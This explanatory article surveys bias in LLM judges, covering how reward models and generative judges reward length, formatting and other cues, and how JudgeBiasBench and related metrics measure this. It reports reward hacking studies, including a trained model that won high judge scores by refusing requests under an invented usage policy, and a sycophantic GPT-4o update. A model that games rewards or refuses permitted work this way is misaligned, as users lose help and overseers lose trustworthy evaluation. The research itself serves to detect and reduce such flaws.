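# Bias-aware training for LLM judges: reinforcement learning and contrastive objectives that separate quality from superficial cues

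## LLM judges and how they are trained

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers to an instruction. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics need a reference answer, which most open-ended questions lack. However, length, a confident tone or tidy formatting can change a judge's verdict even when it has no bearing on the quality of the answer. Such a feature is called a cue, and the systematic change it causes in verdicts is called a judgment bias. Bias-aware training deliberately adds cues to the judge's training examples without changing which answer is better. Following the cues then doesn't help the judge in training, so it should learn to grade on quality alone.

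### What judges are for, and what a bias does there

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for LLM judges: ranking models, supplying the reward that trains a model, and picking the best of several candidate answers. A judge that favours long answers ranks wordier models too high, so people who rely on the ranking may choose a worse model.

A judge's bias compounds when its scores are used to train a model. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores each one, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a superficial cue raises the score, the model gradually produces that cue more often, whether or not its answers improve. Researchers call this reward hacking.

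It is hard to tell with an ordinary judge whether a rising score reflects better answers or more of a superficial cue. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge graded each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen cue and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it was present. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward, using either instruction-following tasks or health questions. They tested four cues: certain words, a set output format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise.

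In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the cue, and the combined reward kept rising while the rubric grade stalled or fell. On health questions, the model rewarded for self-praise did worst, scoring 36.1 on the HealthBench test, against 47.4 for the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. The other two health models that learned their cue still scored slightly higher than before training, but all three such instruction-following models scored lower. A yes-or-no bonus of half a point is cruder than a natural bias, so the harm may not be the same size with ordinary judges.

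Hacking set in by step 68 when the cue was blessing phrases, which were about as common in good health answers as in bad ones. It took until step 478 in the instruction-following runs, where self-praise appeared mostly in failed answers. So a model finds a cue fastest when it often appears in good answers, and such a cue is presumably also the hardest to notice. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the model produced the cue by chance too rarely to learn that it brought a bonus.

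In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of good judgment. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, without deliberately introducing a bias, and then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores. When the judge scored without reasoning first, its scores for the model being trained rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores for that model began to fall.

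Models trained with judges that reasoned first received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but a Llama-3.1-8B model earned them by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, so a weakness that a model learns to exploit in training can also corrupt a leaderboard. In creative writing, the model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above o4-mini.

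The nearest case from a deployed product involves human graders. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift, and that the changes together weakened the main reward that had held sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

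### Two kinds of judge

A generative judge writes its reasoning and verdict as text. A discriminative judge, also called a scalar reward model, maps an instruction and an answer to one number.

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a discriminative judge and a generative judge assess the same pair of answers. The question asks for the height of a prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. One answer states the formula and gets 6. The other divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. The discriminative judge scores each answer separately, giving 5 points to the correct one and 1 to the wrong one. The generative judge reads both answers in a single prompt, writes that the second contains a calculation error, and names the first as better. A short program then extracts that choice from the text.

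Developers build a discriminative judge by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This judge takes little compute to run. It scores each answer alone, so the order of two answers cannot affect its scores, whereas a generative judge that compares two answers in one prompt can be biased towards whichever comes first. Generative judges also need more compute, especially when they reason at length. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, set aside four eight-GPU machines just to host the reasoning judge, as many as they used for the training itself.

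Neither design prevents superficial cues from affecting the score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave a discriminative judge three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The extra clause affected the score far more than the error did, and a number alone doesn't show the reader why.

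A written verdict gives readers reasons to inspect, but those reasons can be wrong. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a generative judge that compares two attempts to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 from largest to smallest. The judge wrongly picks the attempt that puts 9.11 first, and credits it with better formatting and accuracy.

### Learning from preference pairs

Both kinds of judge usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of an instruction and two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The labels come from people or from a stronger model, and they reflect the labeller's habits. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that annotators disagree often enough to limit accuracy on some older preference sets to between 60 and 70%. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that the wordier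 answer tends to be the chosen one in the Nectar dataset but the rejected one in PPE Best-of-K.

For a discriminative judge the standard objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write s⁺ for the judge's score of the chosen answer and s⁻ for its score of the rejected one. The model sets the probability that the chosen answer wins at σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

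**loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)**

On the prism question, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores 1. The difference of 4 means the model gives the correct answer a 98% chance of winning, and the loss is about 0.02. For the correct cat sentence against the padded wrong one, the difference is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18, so the correct sentence has about a 46% chance and the loss is 0.79. Training changes the judge a lot when it ranks a pair in the wrong order and only a little when it already separates the pair well, though the change never quite reaches zero.

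The hinge loss does stop. It is

**loss = max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))**

where m is a margin that the developer fixes in advance. With a margin of 1, the prism pair has a loss of exactly zero and teaches the judge nothing more, while the cat pair has a loss of 1.18.

Both losses depend only on the gap between the two scores, so any feature that helps widen the gap lowers the loss. If most chosen answers in the data are longer than the rejected answers they are paired with, a judge can easily get most pairs right by adding points for length. Ye and colleagues say this is how scalar judges come to favour verbose answers. The losses don't distinguish points for correctness from points for length, so separating the two requires changing either the pairs or the objective.

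### Learning to write a verdict

A generative judge outputs text, so its training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on written verdicts. The developer collects example judgments, usually from a stronger model, and trains the judge to assign a higher probability to each word in them, given the prompt and the preceding words. The example sets can be small. Huang and colleagues filtered 10,000 preference pairs down to 707 that were hard, varied and reliably labeled, with reasoning written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

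The verdicts "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and "Answer 2 has logical errors, so answer 1 is better" have nearly identical wording but are correct for different pairs of answers. Ye and colleagues argue that a judge trained only to imitate such verdicts may learn the shared pattern without learning to check which answer has the errors. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning alone was insufficient.

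Reinforcement learning offers a way round this, because a program can check the judge's choice against the label on a preference pair. The judge writes its own reasoning and then states a choice. For bias-aware training, *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 if it does not, and subtracts 0.5 if the output breaks the required format. Nobody has to grade the reasoning. If it improves, it does so because some lines of reasoning lead to the right choice more often than others.

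The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the judge writes several verdicts, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if three of four verdicts on a pair are right, and the rewards are 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right verdict then scores +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training makes the words of the right verdicts more probable and those of the wrong one less probable, and a cap on the size of each update keeps the process stable. If all four verdicts are right, every score is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The judge therefore learns only from pairs it sometimes gets wrong, and pairs in which the worse answer has a superficial cue that the judge tends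 to favor are a good source of these.

Whether a generative judge trained this way beats a discriminative one seems to depend on the base model. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and HelpSteer2-Pref as the training data, the generative judge scored 85.3% and the discriminative (Bradley-Terry) judge 77.3%. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the scores were 84.1% and 83.9%. Each generative score is the better of two training variants, only one of which used GRPO, so these scores slightly overstate the method's performance.

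### Four general benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also test their judges on four general benchmarks, to check that judges that resist superficial cues can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts and tests whether a judge picks the verified better answer in chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. It is fairly easy by now: models score about 20 points lower on its successor, according to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*.
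- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one by the same model. It has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.
- RMB, which comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, tests helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 real-world scenarios, with over 18,000 pairs.
- RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat scores, tests whether a judge notices small errors when style varies. Liu and colleagues wrote the right and the wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared every combination, so this benchmark already measures resistance to some cues.

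The two kinds of judge are scored differently on these benchmarks. A discriminative judge is right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time. Zhou and colleagues ask a generative judge about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and count it right only if it picks the chosen answer both times. Independent random guesses would be right both times on a quarter of the pairs. A generative judge's 50% is therefore well above chance and is not comparable with a discriminative judge's 60%.

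JudgeBench's small size also makes it hard to distinguish judges with similar scores. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 350, so their results appear to exclude the further 270 pairs, built from Claude models' answers, that *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) describes. On 350 pairs, a three-point gap between two judges is about ten pairs. For a judge that gets around half the pairs right, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is roughly five points either way.

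## What counts as a bias, and how it is measured

To call a judge biased, we need some account of what its verdict should depend on. Zhou and colleagues give one in two formulas and use it to build JudgeBiasBench, a set of answer pairs for measuring judgment bias.

### Bias and error

A judge receives an instruction, two answers, and a judging context C, which covers whatever else the prompt contains, such as the order of the answers or a remark about them. It returns a verdict s. Let Q₁ and Q₂ stand for how well each answer does the task that the instruction sets. Ideally the verdict depends on nothing else:

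**s = f(Q₁, Q₂)**

Each answer also has features that don't matter for the task, such as its tone or layout. Call these Z₁ and Z₂. In practice, they affect the verdict too, and so does the context:

**s = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)**

A judge has a judgment bias if changing Z or C systematically changes its verdicts while Q₁ and Q₂ stay the same. A cue can be part of an answer, like a confident tone, or outside it, like a claim about what most people prefer. Many judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so establishing a bias requires a pattern over many pairs, not just one changed verdict.

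Judges can also make mistakes that no superficial cue causes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two answers to "What is the square root of 36?" One answer is 6, with the explanation that 6 times 6 equals 36, and the other is 7, with the explanation that 7 times 7 equals 36. The answers are similar in wording, length and tone, so a judge that picks 7 has failed to check the multiplication. This is a judgment error because the judge misread Q without being influenced by Z or C.

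Earlier benchmarks counted some errors as biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark that lists twelve biases, including "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice broken reasoning. Zhou and colleagues class this as an error. The distinction matters because errors and biases need different remedies. A judge that can't multiply needs more knowledge or better reasoning, and removing cues from its prompts won't help.

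The two failures are harder to separate in measurements, because a judge follows cues more easily when it is unsure about quality. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran CALM's tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An emotional tone, or a fake citation on the better answer, however, reversed even confident verdicts. In CALM's own results, cues also had more effect on preference data, where the two answers are often close in quality, than on factual questions. A measured bias rate therefore depends on how hard the pairs are as well as on the judge.

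### Twelve cues in four families

JudgeBiasBench covers twelve cues, which Zhou and colleagues group by whether they come from the style of an answer, the context, the layout of the comparison, or the apparent identity of the writer.

| Family | Cue | What the judge favours | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | Longer answers | 291 |
| | Authority | Citations and references to experts | 380 |
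| | Formatting ("beauty") | Headings, bold type and other attractive layout | 304 |
| | Assertiveness | Confident wording | 351 |
| | Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | 295 |
| | Sentiment | A particular emotional tone | 397 |
| | Concreteness | Specific numbers and technical terms | 362 |
| Context | Bandwagon | The answer that most people allegedly prefer | 500 |
| | Superficial reflection | An answer that seems to follow a pause for thought | 500 |
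| Presentation | Position | The answer in a particular place | 500 |
| Diversity | Gender | Answers without a stated gender, or with a particular one | 327 |
| | Race | Answers without a stated race, or with a particular one | 297 |

The question "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?" can illustrate all four families of bias. The right answer is 0.9. In the superficial quality version, the wrong answer cites a made-up book, "the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)". In the context version, the prompt adds that 90% of people believe the wrong answer is better. In the presentation version, the two answers swap places. In the diversity version, the right answer begins with "I am a woman."

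The list of twelve cues is not complete, so a judge that resists all of them may still follow others. CALM, for example, also tests whether judges favour their own answers and whether they react to irrelevant remarks about the assistant that wrote an answer. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases automatically. Its test set, JudgeBench-Pro, adds biases to JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o gets 74.7% of the modified pairs wrong.

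### When a feature is part of quality

The definition requires a decision about which features belong to Q and which to Z. For several cues, the answer depends on the instruction.

Length is the best-studied bias. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers pasted three times in a row or padded with broad, unrelated details lost more often than they won. Answers to a prompt asking for full detail won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. If so, some apparent length bias is the judge correctly rewarding content.

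But more information isn't always better. In one of their examples, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long essay on context and nuance, while people preferred a much shorter answer. The same extra paragraphs could be valuable if the user had asked for a thorough explanation. Length is never quality in itself, but it is often a sign of quality, depending on the instruction.

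Formatting raises a similar problem, since headings and lists can help a reader find things. Zhou and colleagues, who built training data with the same twelve cues, discarded one pair because GPT-4o, which checked the pairs, judged the rejected answer to be better. The user had written "I want to argue with you", and the chosen answer agreed and asked for a topic. The rejected answer, written to carry attractive formatting, was a structured guide to productive debate. GPT-4o's verdict is debatable, because the user asked for an argument and only the chosen answer offered one. GPT-4o may have caught a flawed pair, or the formatting may have biased its judgment.

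Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten test pairs in JudgeBiasBench and found that the better answer was still better in 97 of them. Of the seven superficial cues, formatting had the lowest rate, at 14 of 16 pairs. Their check supports the claim that rewriting rarely changed the substance of the answers. However, the students were instructed that the added feature "is never a reason to prefer a response", so their check can't show whether formatting sometimes deserves credit.

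Citations are even harder to classify. A real citation lets the reader verify a claim, so for many questions it is part of an answer's quality, but an invented one is a defect that a judge may be right to penalize. CALM's citations are all invented, and Lukassen and colleagues, who reused them, found some implausible. They point out that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to prefer answers without citations.

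The definition is still useful, but these cases limit what a test can establish. A benchmark can measure bias only on pairs of answers where people agree which is better when they ignore the cue. If changing the cue also changes an answer's quality, a changed verdict may be reasonable.

### Building JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each cue from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of answer pairs that people had compared. For every cue except length, they took only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the chosen one, so that length would not distort the other measurements.

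They then added the cue in a way that should push the judge towards the wrong answer:

- **Superficial quality:** Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It added the feature to the rejected answer and weakened or removed it in the chosen one, and left the rest of the content as unchanged as possible.
- **Bandwagon:** the prompt gained a sentence claiming that most people prefer the rejected answer.
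- **Superficial reflection:** the chosen answer came first, and the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" stood between the two, as if the second answer corrected the first.
- **Position:** the chosen answer came first in the original version and second in the altered one.
- **Gender and race:** the chosen answer gained an opening statement of identity.

Rewriting can accidentally make the rejected answer better. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the altered pairs again, and kept only those where it agreed with the original human preference. They applied this filter to the superficial and identity cues, which change the text of an answer, and kept 3,004 of 4,500 pairs. With the 1,500 pairs for the other three cues, the benchmark has 4,504 pairs.

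The filter probably makes the benchmark somewhat too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge, so filtering with it also removes pairs where the human preference was correct but the cue led the model to the wrong choice. Pairs that strong judges get wrong are therefore under-represented.

The filter also checks only the altered version of each pair. If rewriting widens the gap in quality, the pair passes, and the altered version is easier to judge than the original. Some judges may then do better when the cue is present, for reasons unrelated to the cue.

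### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest measurements are a judge's accuracy on the original pairs (clean accuracy) and on the altered pairs (injected accuracy). Comparing the two shows the net effect of the cue, but changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Zhou and colleagues therefore introduce the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), which looks only at pairs that the judge originally got right:

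**BSR = (pairs right before and wrong after) / (pairs right before)**

Suppose a judge gets 8 of 10 original pairs right. Adding a cue to the worse answer in each pair makes 4 of those 8 verdicts wrong, and the 2 verdicts that were already wrong stay wrong. The BSR is 4/8, or 50%. Clean accuracy is 80% and injected accuracy is 40%.

CALM uses a different measure, the robustness rate, which is the share of all verdicts that stay the same after the change, whether they were right or wrong. Here 6 of 10 verdicts stay the same, so the robustness rate is 60%. Unlike with BSR, a higher robustness rate is better.

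Neither number is enough alone. The table compares this judge (A) with two other invented judges on ten pairs, again with the cue on the worse answer.

| | A: follows the cue | B: avoids the cue | C: ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Right, then wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Injected accuracy | 40% | 100% | 80% |
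| BSR | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Robustness rate | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Judge B penalises any answer that carries the cue. Its BSR is a perfect 0%, the same as judge C's, because BSR leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. The robustness rate shows that the cue affects judge B, but doesn't distinguish it from judge A, which has the opposite bias.

Judge B's accuracy falls when the cue is on the better answer, because it rejects good answers for carrying the cue. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern in real judges by placing cues on either answer. The median accuracy of five LLM judges from 2026 rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer carried a fake citation, and fell to 31% when the better answer did. Padding the worse answer raised the median from 97% to 98%, while padding the better answer lowered it to 85%. A test with cues only on the worse answer would have made these judges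 look robust, or even improved.

JudgeBiasBench adds each cue only to the better answer or only to the worse one. Citations and confident wording go on the worse answer because judges are assumed to like them, and statements of identity go on the better answer because judges are assumed to dislike them. A judge with the opposite tendency can get a low BSR. The position test likewise detects only a preference for the first answer, although five of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested leaned towards the second.

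One remedy is to report both directions separately. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the small model Qwen3-4B on two-option questions. The model's accuracy was 66% without a cue, 71% when a claimed majority backed the right option, and 63% when it backed the wrong one. Position mattered far more. The model was right 92% of the time when the right option came first and 41% when it came second.

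Chance also affects these measures. A judge that tosses a coin has no bias, but about half of its right verdicts become wrong the second time, so its BSR is about 50%, as is its robustness rate. To account for this, CALM includes a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees an unchanged prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the robustness rate from the consistency rate and call the result the excess.

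For example, suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue alone would reverse 20. Chance undoes 2 of those 20 reversals and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts. In total, 26 verdicts change, and the excess is 26 − 10 = 16. This understates the cue's true effect of 20, but it is closer than the raw 26. The BSR formula has no such correction, so it can overstate the bias of an inconsistent generative judge. Discriminative judges rarely have this problem because they normally give the same answer the same score each time.

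### Results for judges without bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven generative and seven discriminative judges that had not had bias-aware training. Overall BSR ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. The table shows a selection of these results, including those for the three cues that Zhou and colleagues single out as persistent problems.

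| Judge | Overall BSR (%) | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
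| Auto-J-13B | 38.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |

The last two are discriminative judges. The position and context tests don't apply to them, so their overall figures cover nine cues instead of twelve.

Formatting and length are the strongest cues, reversing about 35% and 33% of right verdicts on average across all 18 judges. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best judges, formatting reverses more than a fifth of right verdicts, compared with 3.1% for citations. Some of the effect of formatting and length may arise because it is hard to change a long or well-formatted answer without changing its quality. The effect of position varies much more between judges and averages 25% over the eleven generative judges, about the same as for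 a claimed majority.

The four models fine-tuned for judging did worse than the large general models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial patterns. But the fine-tuned judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so their size could explain the difference. Selene-1-Mini, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for judging, showed less bias than the original model. Its BSR is 23.9%, compared with the 31.6% that Zhou and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B.

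They also attribute the low scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reasoning. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, does almost as well overall. Its main weakness is position bias, so reasoning may help with some cues more than others.

Statements of gender and race reversed 15% to 55% of discriminative judges' correct verdicts, generally more than for generative judges. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges have learned discriminatory associations. A simpler possible explanation is that judges lower their scores for any irrelevant opening, such as "I am a woman" in an answer about decimals. Lukassen and colleagues controlled for this by also labelling the assistant a "software engineer". In the decision models they tested, this neutral label changed about as many verdicts as the identity labels did. JudgeBiasBench has no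 neutral opening for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the effect comes from gender or race.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how often cues mislead a judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B choose the better answer in 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but cues mislead the first about twice as often, with BSRs of 23.3% and 11.4%.

The counts behind these rates show what BSR leaves out. On 3,004 pairs, the cues turned 588 of the first model's verdicts from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right. For the Skywork model, the numbers were 288 and 243. Accuracy with the cues injected is therefore about 69% for the first model and 81% for the Skywork model, and their robustness rates are about 75% and 82%. The Skywork model loses less than two percentage points of accuracy but changes its verdict on 531 pairs. It may be penalizing answers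 that contain some of the cues, or the rewriting may have made some pairs easier to judge, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and position bias has since weakened in leading models. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for their five judges from 2026. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changes 14.7% of its verdicts when the order is reversed. Small models also remain easy to mislead. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) used a measure much like BSR and found that a note to the evaluator, added to the wrong answer, reversed at most 2.3% of the right verdicts of four judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, but 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's.

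## When quality and a cue can be told apart at all

JudgeBiasBench measures bias by changing a cue and running the judge again. Most collections of verdicts contain no such altered versions and record only which answers the judge preferred. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that these ordinary comparisons, however many there are, don't contain the information needed to estimate how much the judge favors a cue such as length and subtract that from each answer's score.

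### Why comparisons alone are not enough

Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a true quality θ (theta) and a value x, which is 1 if the answer carries the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The cue is worth c points to the judge. The judge's preferences then depend on

**apparent quality = θ + c·x**

and the probability that it prefers answer a to answer b is

**P(a beats b) = σ((θₐ + c·xₐ) − (θ_b + c·x_b))**

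Now take any number δ (delta), add δ·x to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. Each answer's apparent quality becomes

**(θ + δ·x) + (c − δ)·x = θ + c·x**

which is what it was before. Every comparison keeps the same probability, so the verdicts fit the new values exactly as well as the old ones. Statisticians call θ and c non-identifiable in this situation.

For example, suppose answer A has quality 2 and no cue, and answer B has quality 1 and a cue worth 1.5 points. B's apparent quality is 2.5, so the judge prefers B 62% of the time, although A is better. If B instead has quality 2.5 and the cue is worth nothing, the judge still prefers B 62% of the time, but B is now the better answer. Adding more answers with the cue doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a third answer with quality 0 in the first case would have the same apparent quality as one with quality 1.5 in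 the second.

The full model also includes a preference for whichever answer comes first. This preference is identifiable because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result was already known in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more broadly that even complete knowledge of what people do doesn't reveal what they want, unless the observer assumes something about their mistakes. Someone who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst option by their own standards. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the two are about equally simple.

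Leaderboards that correct for length avoid the exact problem because they rate models instead of single answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns each ability parameter to a language model. Each model writes both long and short answers, so the verdicts can determine a coefficient for length. But that coefficient measures bias only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

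### Judging the same answer with and without the cue

The two explanations of the judge's preference for B make different predictions about a version of B with the same content but no cue.

| | The cue is worth 1.5 | The cue is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 2 | 2 |
| Quality of B | 1 | 2.5 |
| Judge prefers B to A | 62% | 62% |
| Judge prefers plain B to A | 27% | 62% |
| Judge prefers B to plain B | 82% | 50% |

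The last row is the most direct test. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and only the value of the cue remains.

Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models as judges. They assembled short overviews of the Moon from true and false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each overview had a terse version and a longer one, which added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to every statement. The judges compared every text with every other, in both orders. This produced 48 pools of verdicts, each containing between 240 and 6,320 comparisons.

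The researchers then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. The first analysis gave every text its own quality. They tried values of c across a range of two points, refitting the qualities each time, and the fit changed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools. A difference of one nat means that the data are about 2.7 times as likely. The second analysis gave the two versions of an overview a single shared quality. The fit then varied by 10.8 nats in the smallest pools and 172.7 in the largest. In the largest pools, the verdicts were therefore about 10⁷⁵ times as likely under the best value of c as under the worst one tried.

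The flat result follows from the algebra. The paired result is more interesting because the verdicts were identical in both analyses, so the extra information came from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. That was true by construction here, but with real answers someone has to decide whether it is. An explanation cut to half its length may have lost something the reader needed. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly notes how hard it is to produce a version of a response that is half as long and otherwise the same.

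Rewriting can also change features that nobody meant to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review full of typos, which a reward model scored at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the increase does not show that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

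Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. This cancels the side effects of rewriting if they are the same in both directions and don't interact with the cue. For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with this method than when simply comparing the scores of long and short answers. So part of what looks like length bias may come from other features of long answers.

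### Correcting a judge without paired versions

Without paired versions, statistical software will still produce a value for c, but it needs a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues show that the usual prior, which pulls all the estimates towards zero, attributes to the cue whatever part of apparent quality rises and falls with it. In effect, the correction assumes that good answers carry the cue no more often than bad ones.

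The assumption held in a separate set of Moon overviews, where the researchers had assigned the extra clauses independently of quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best overviews that the ranking found from 50% to 82%, though it did not help most of the strongest judges. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, it lowered the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also rewards detail. The correction may have removed real information about quality or a bias that the two judges share.

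In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the cue rose, and eventually it did harm. The harm began at a correlation of 0.22 when the bias was weak (c = 0.5) and at 0.60 when it was strong (c = 3). Pool size also mattered. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these numbers as a threshold for a new task. A developer couldn't easily apply one, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the true quality.

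Their alternative is to collect a few trusted labels, or anchors, and switch the correction on only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. They tested this on 60 pools, drawing 100 sets of anchors for each. With five anchors, the test wrongly switched the correction on in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, although 60 pools are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The test is overly conservative, and even with 40 anchors it switched the correction on in only 59% of the trials where the cue was unrelated to quality. Forty anchors from a strong model cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on a pool, but a developer can reuse the decision for similar tasks.

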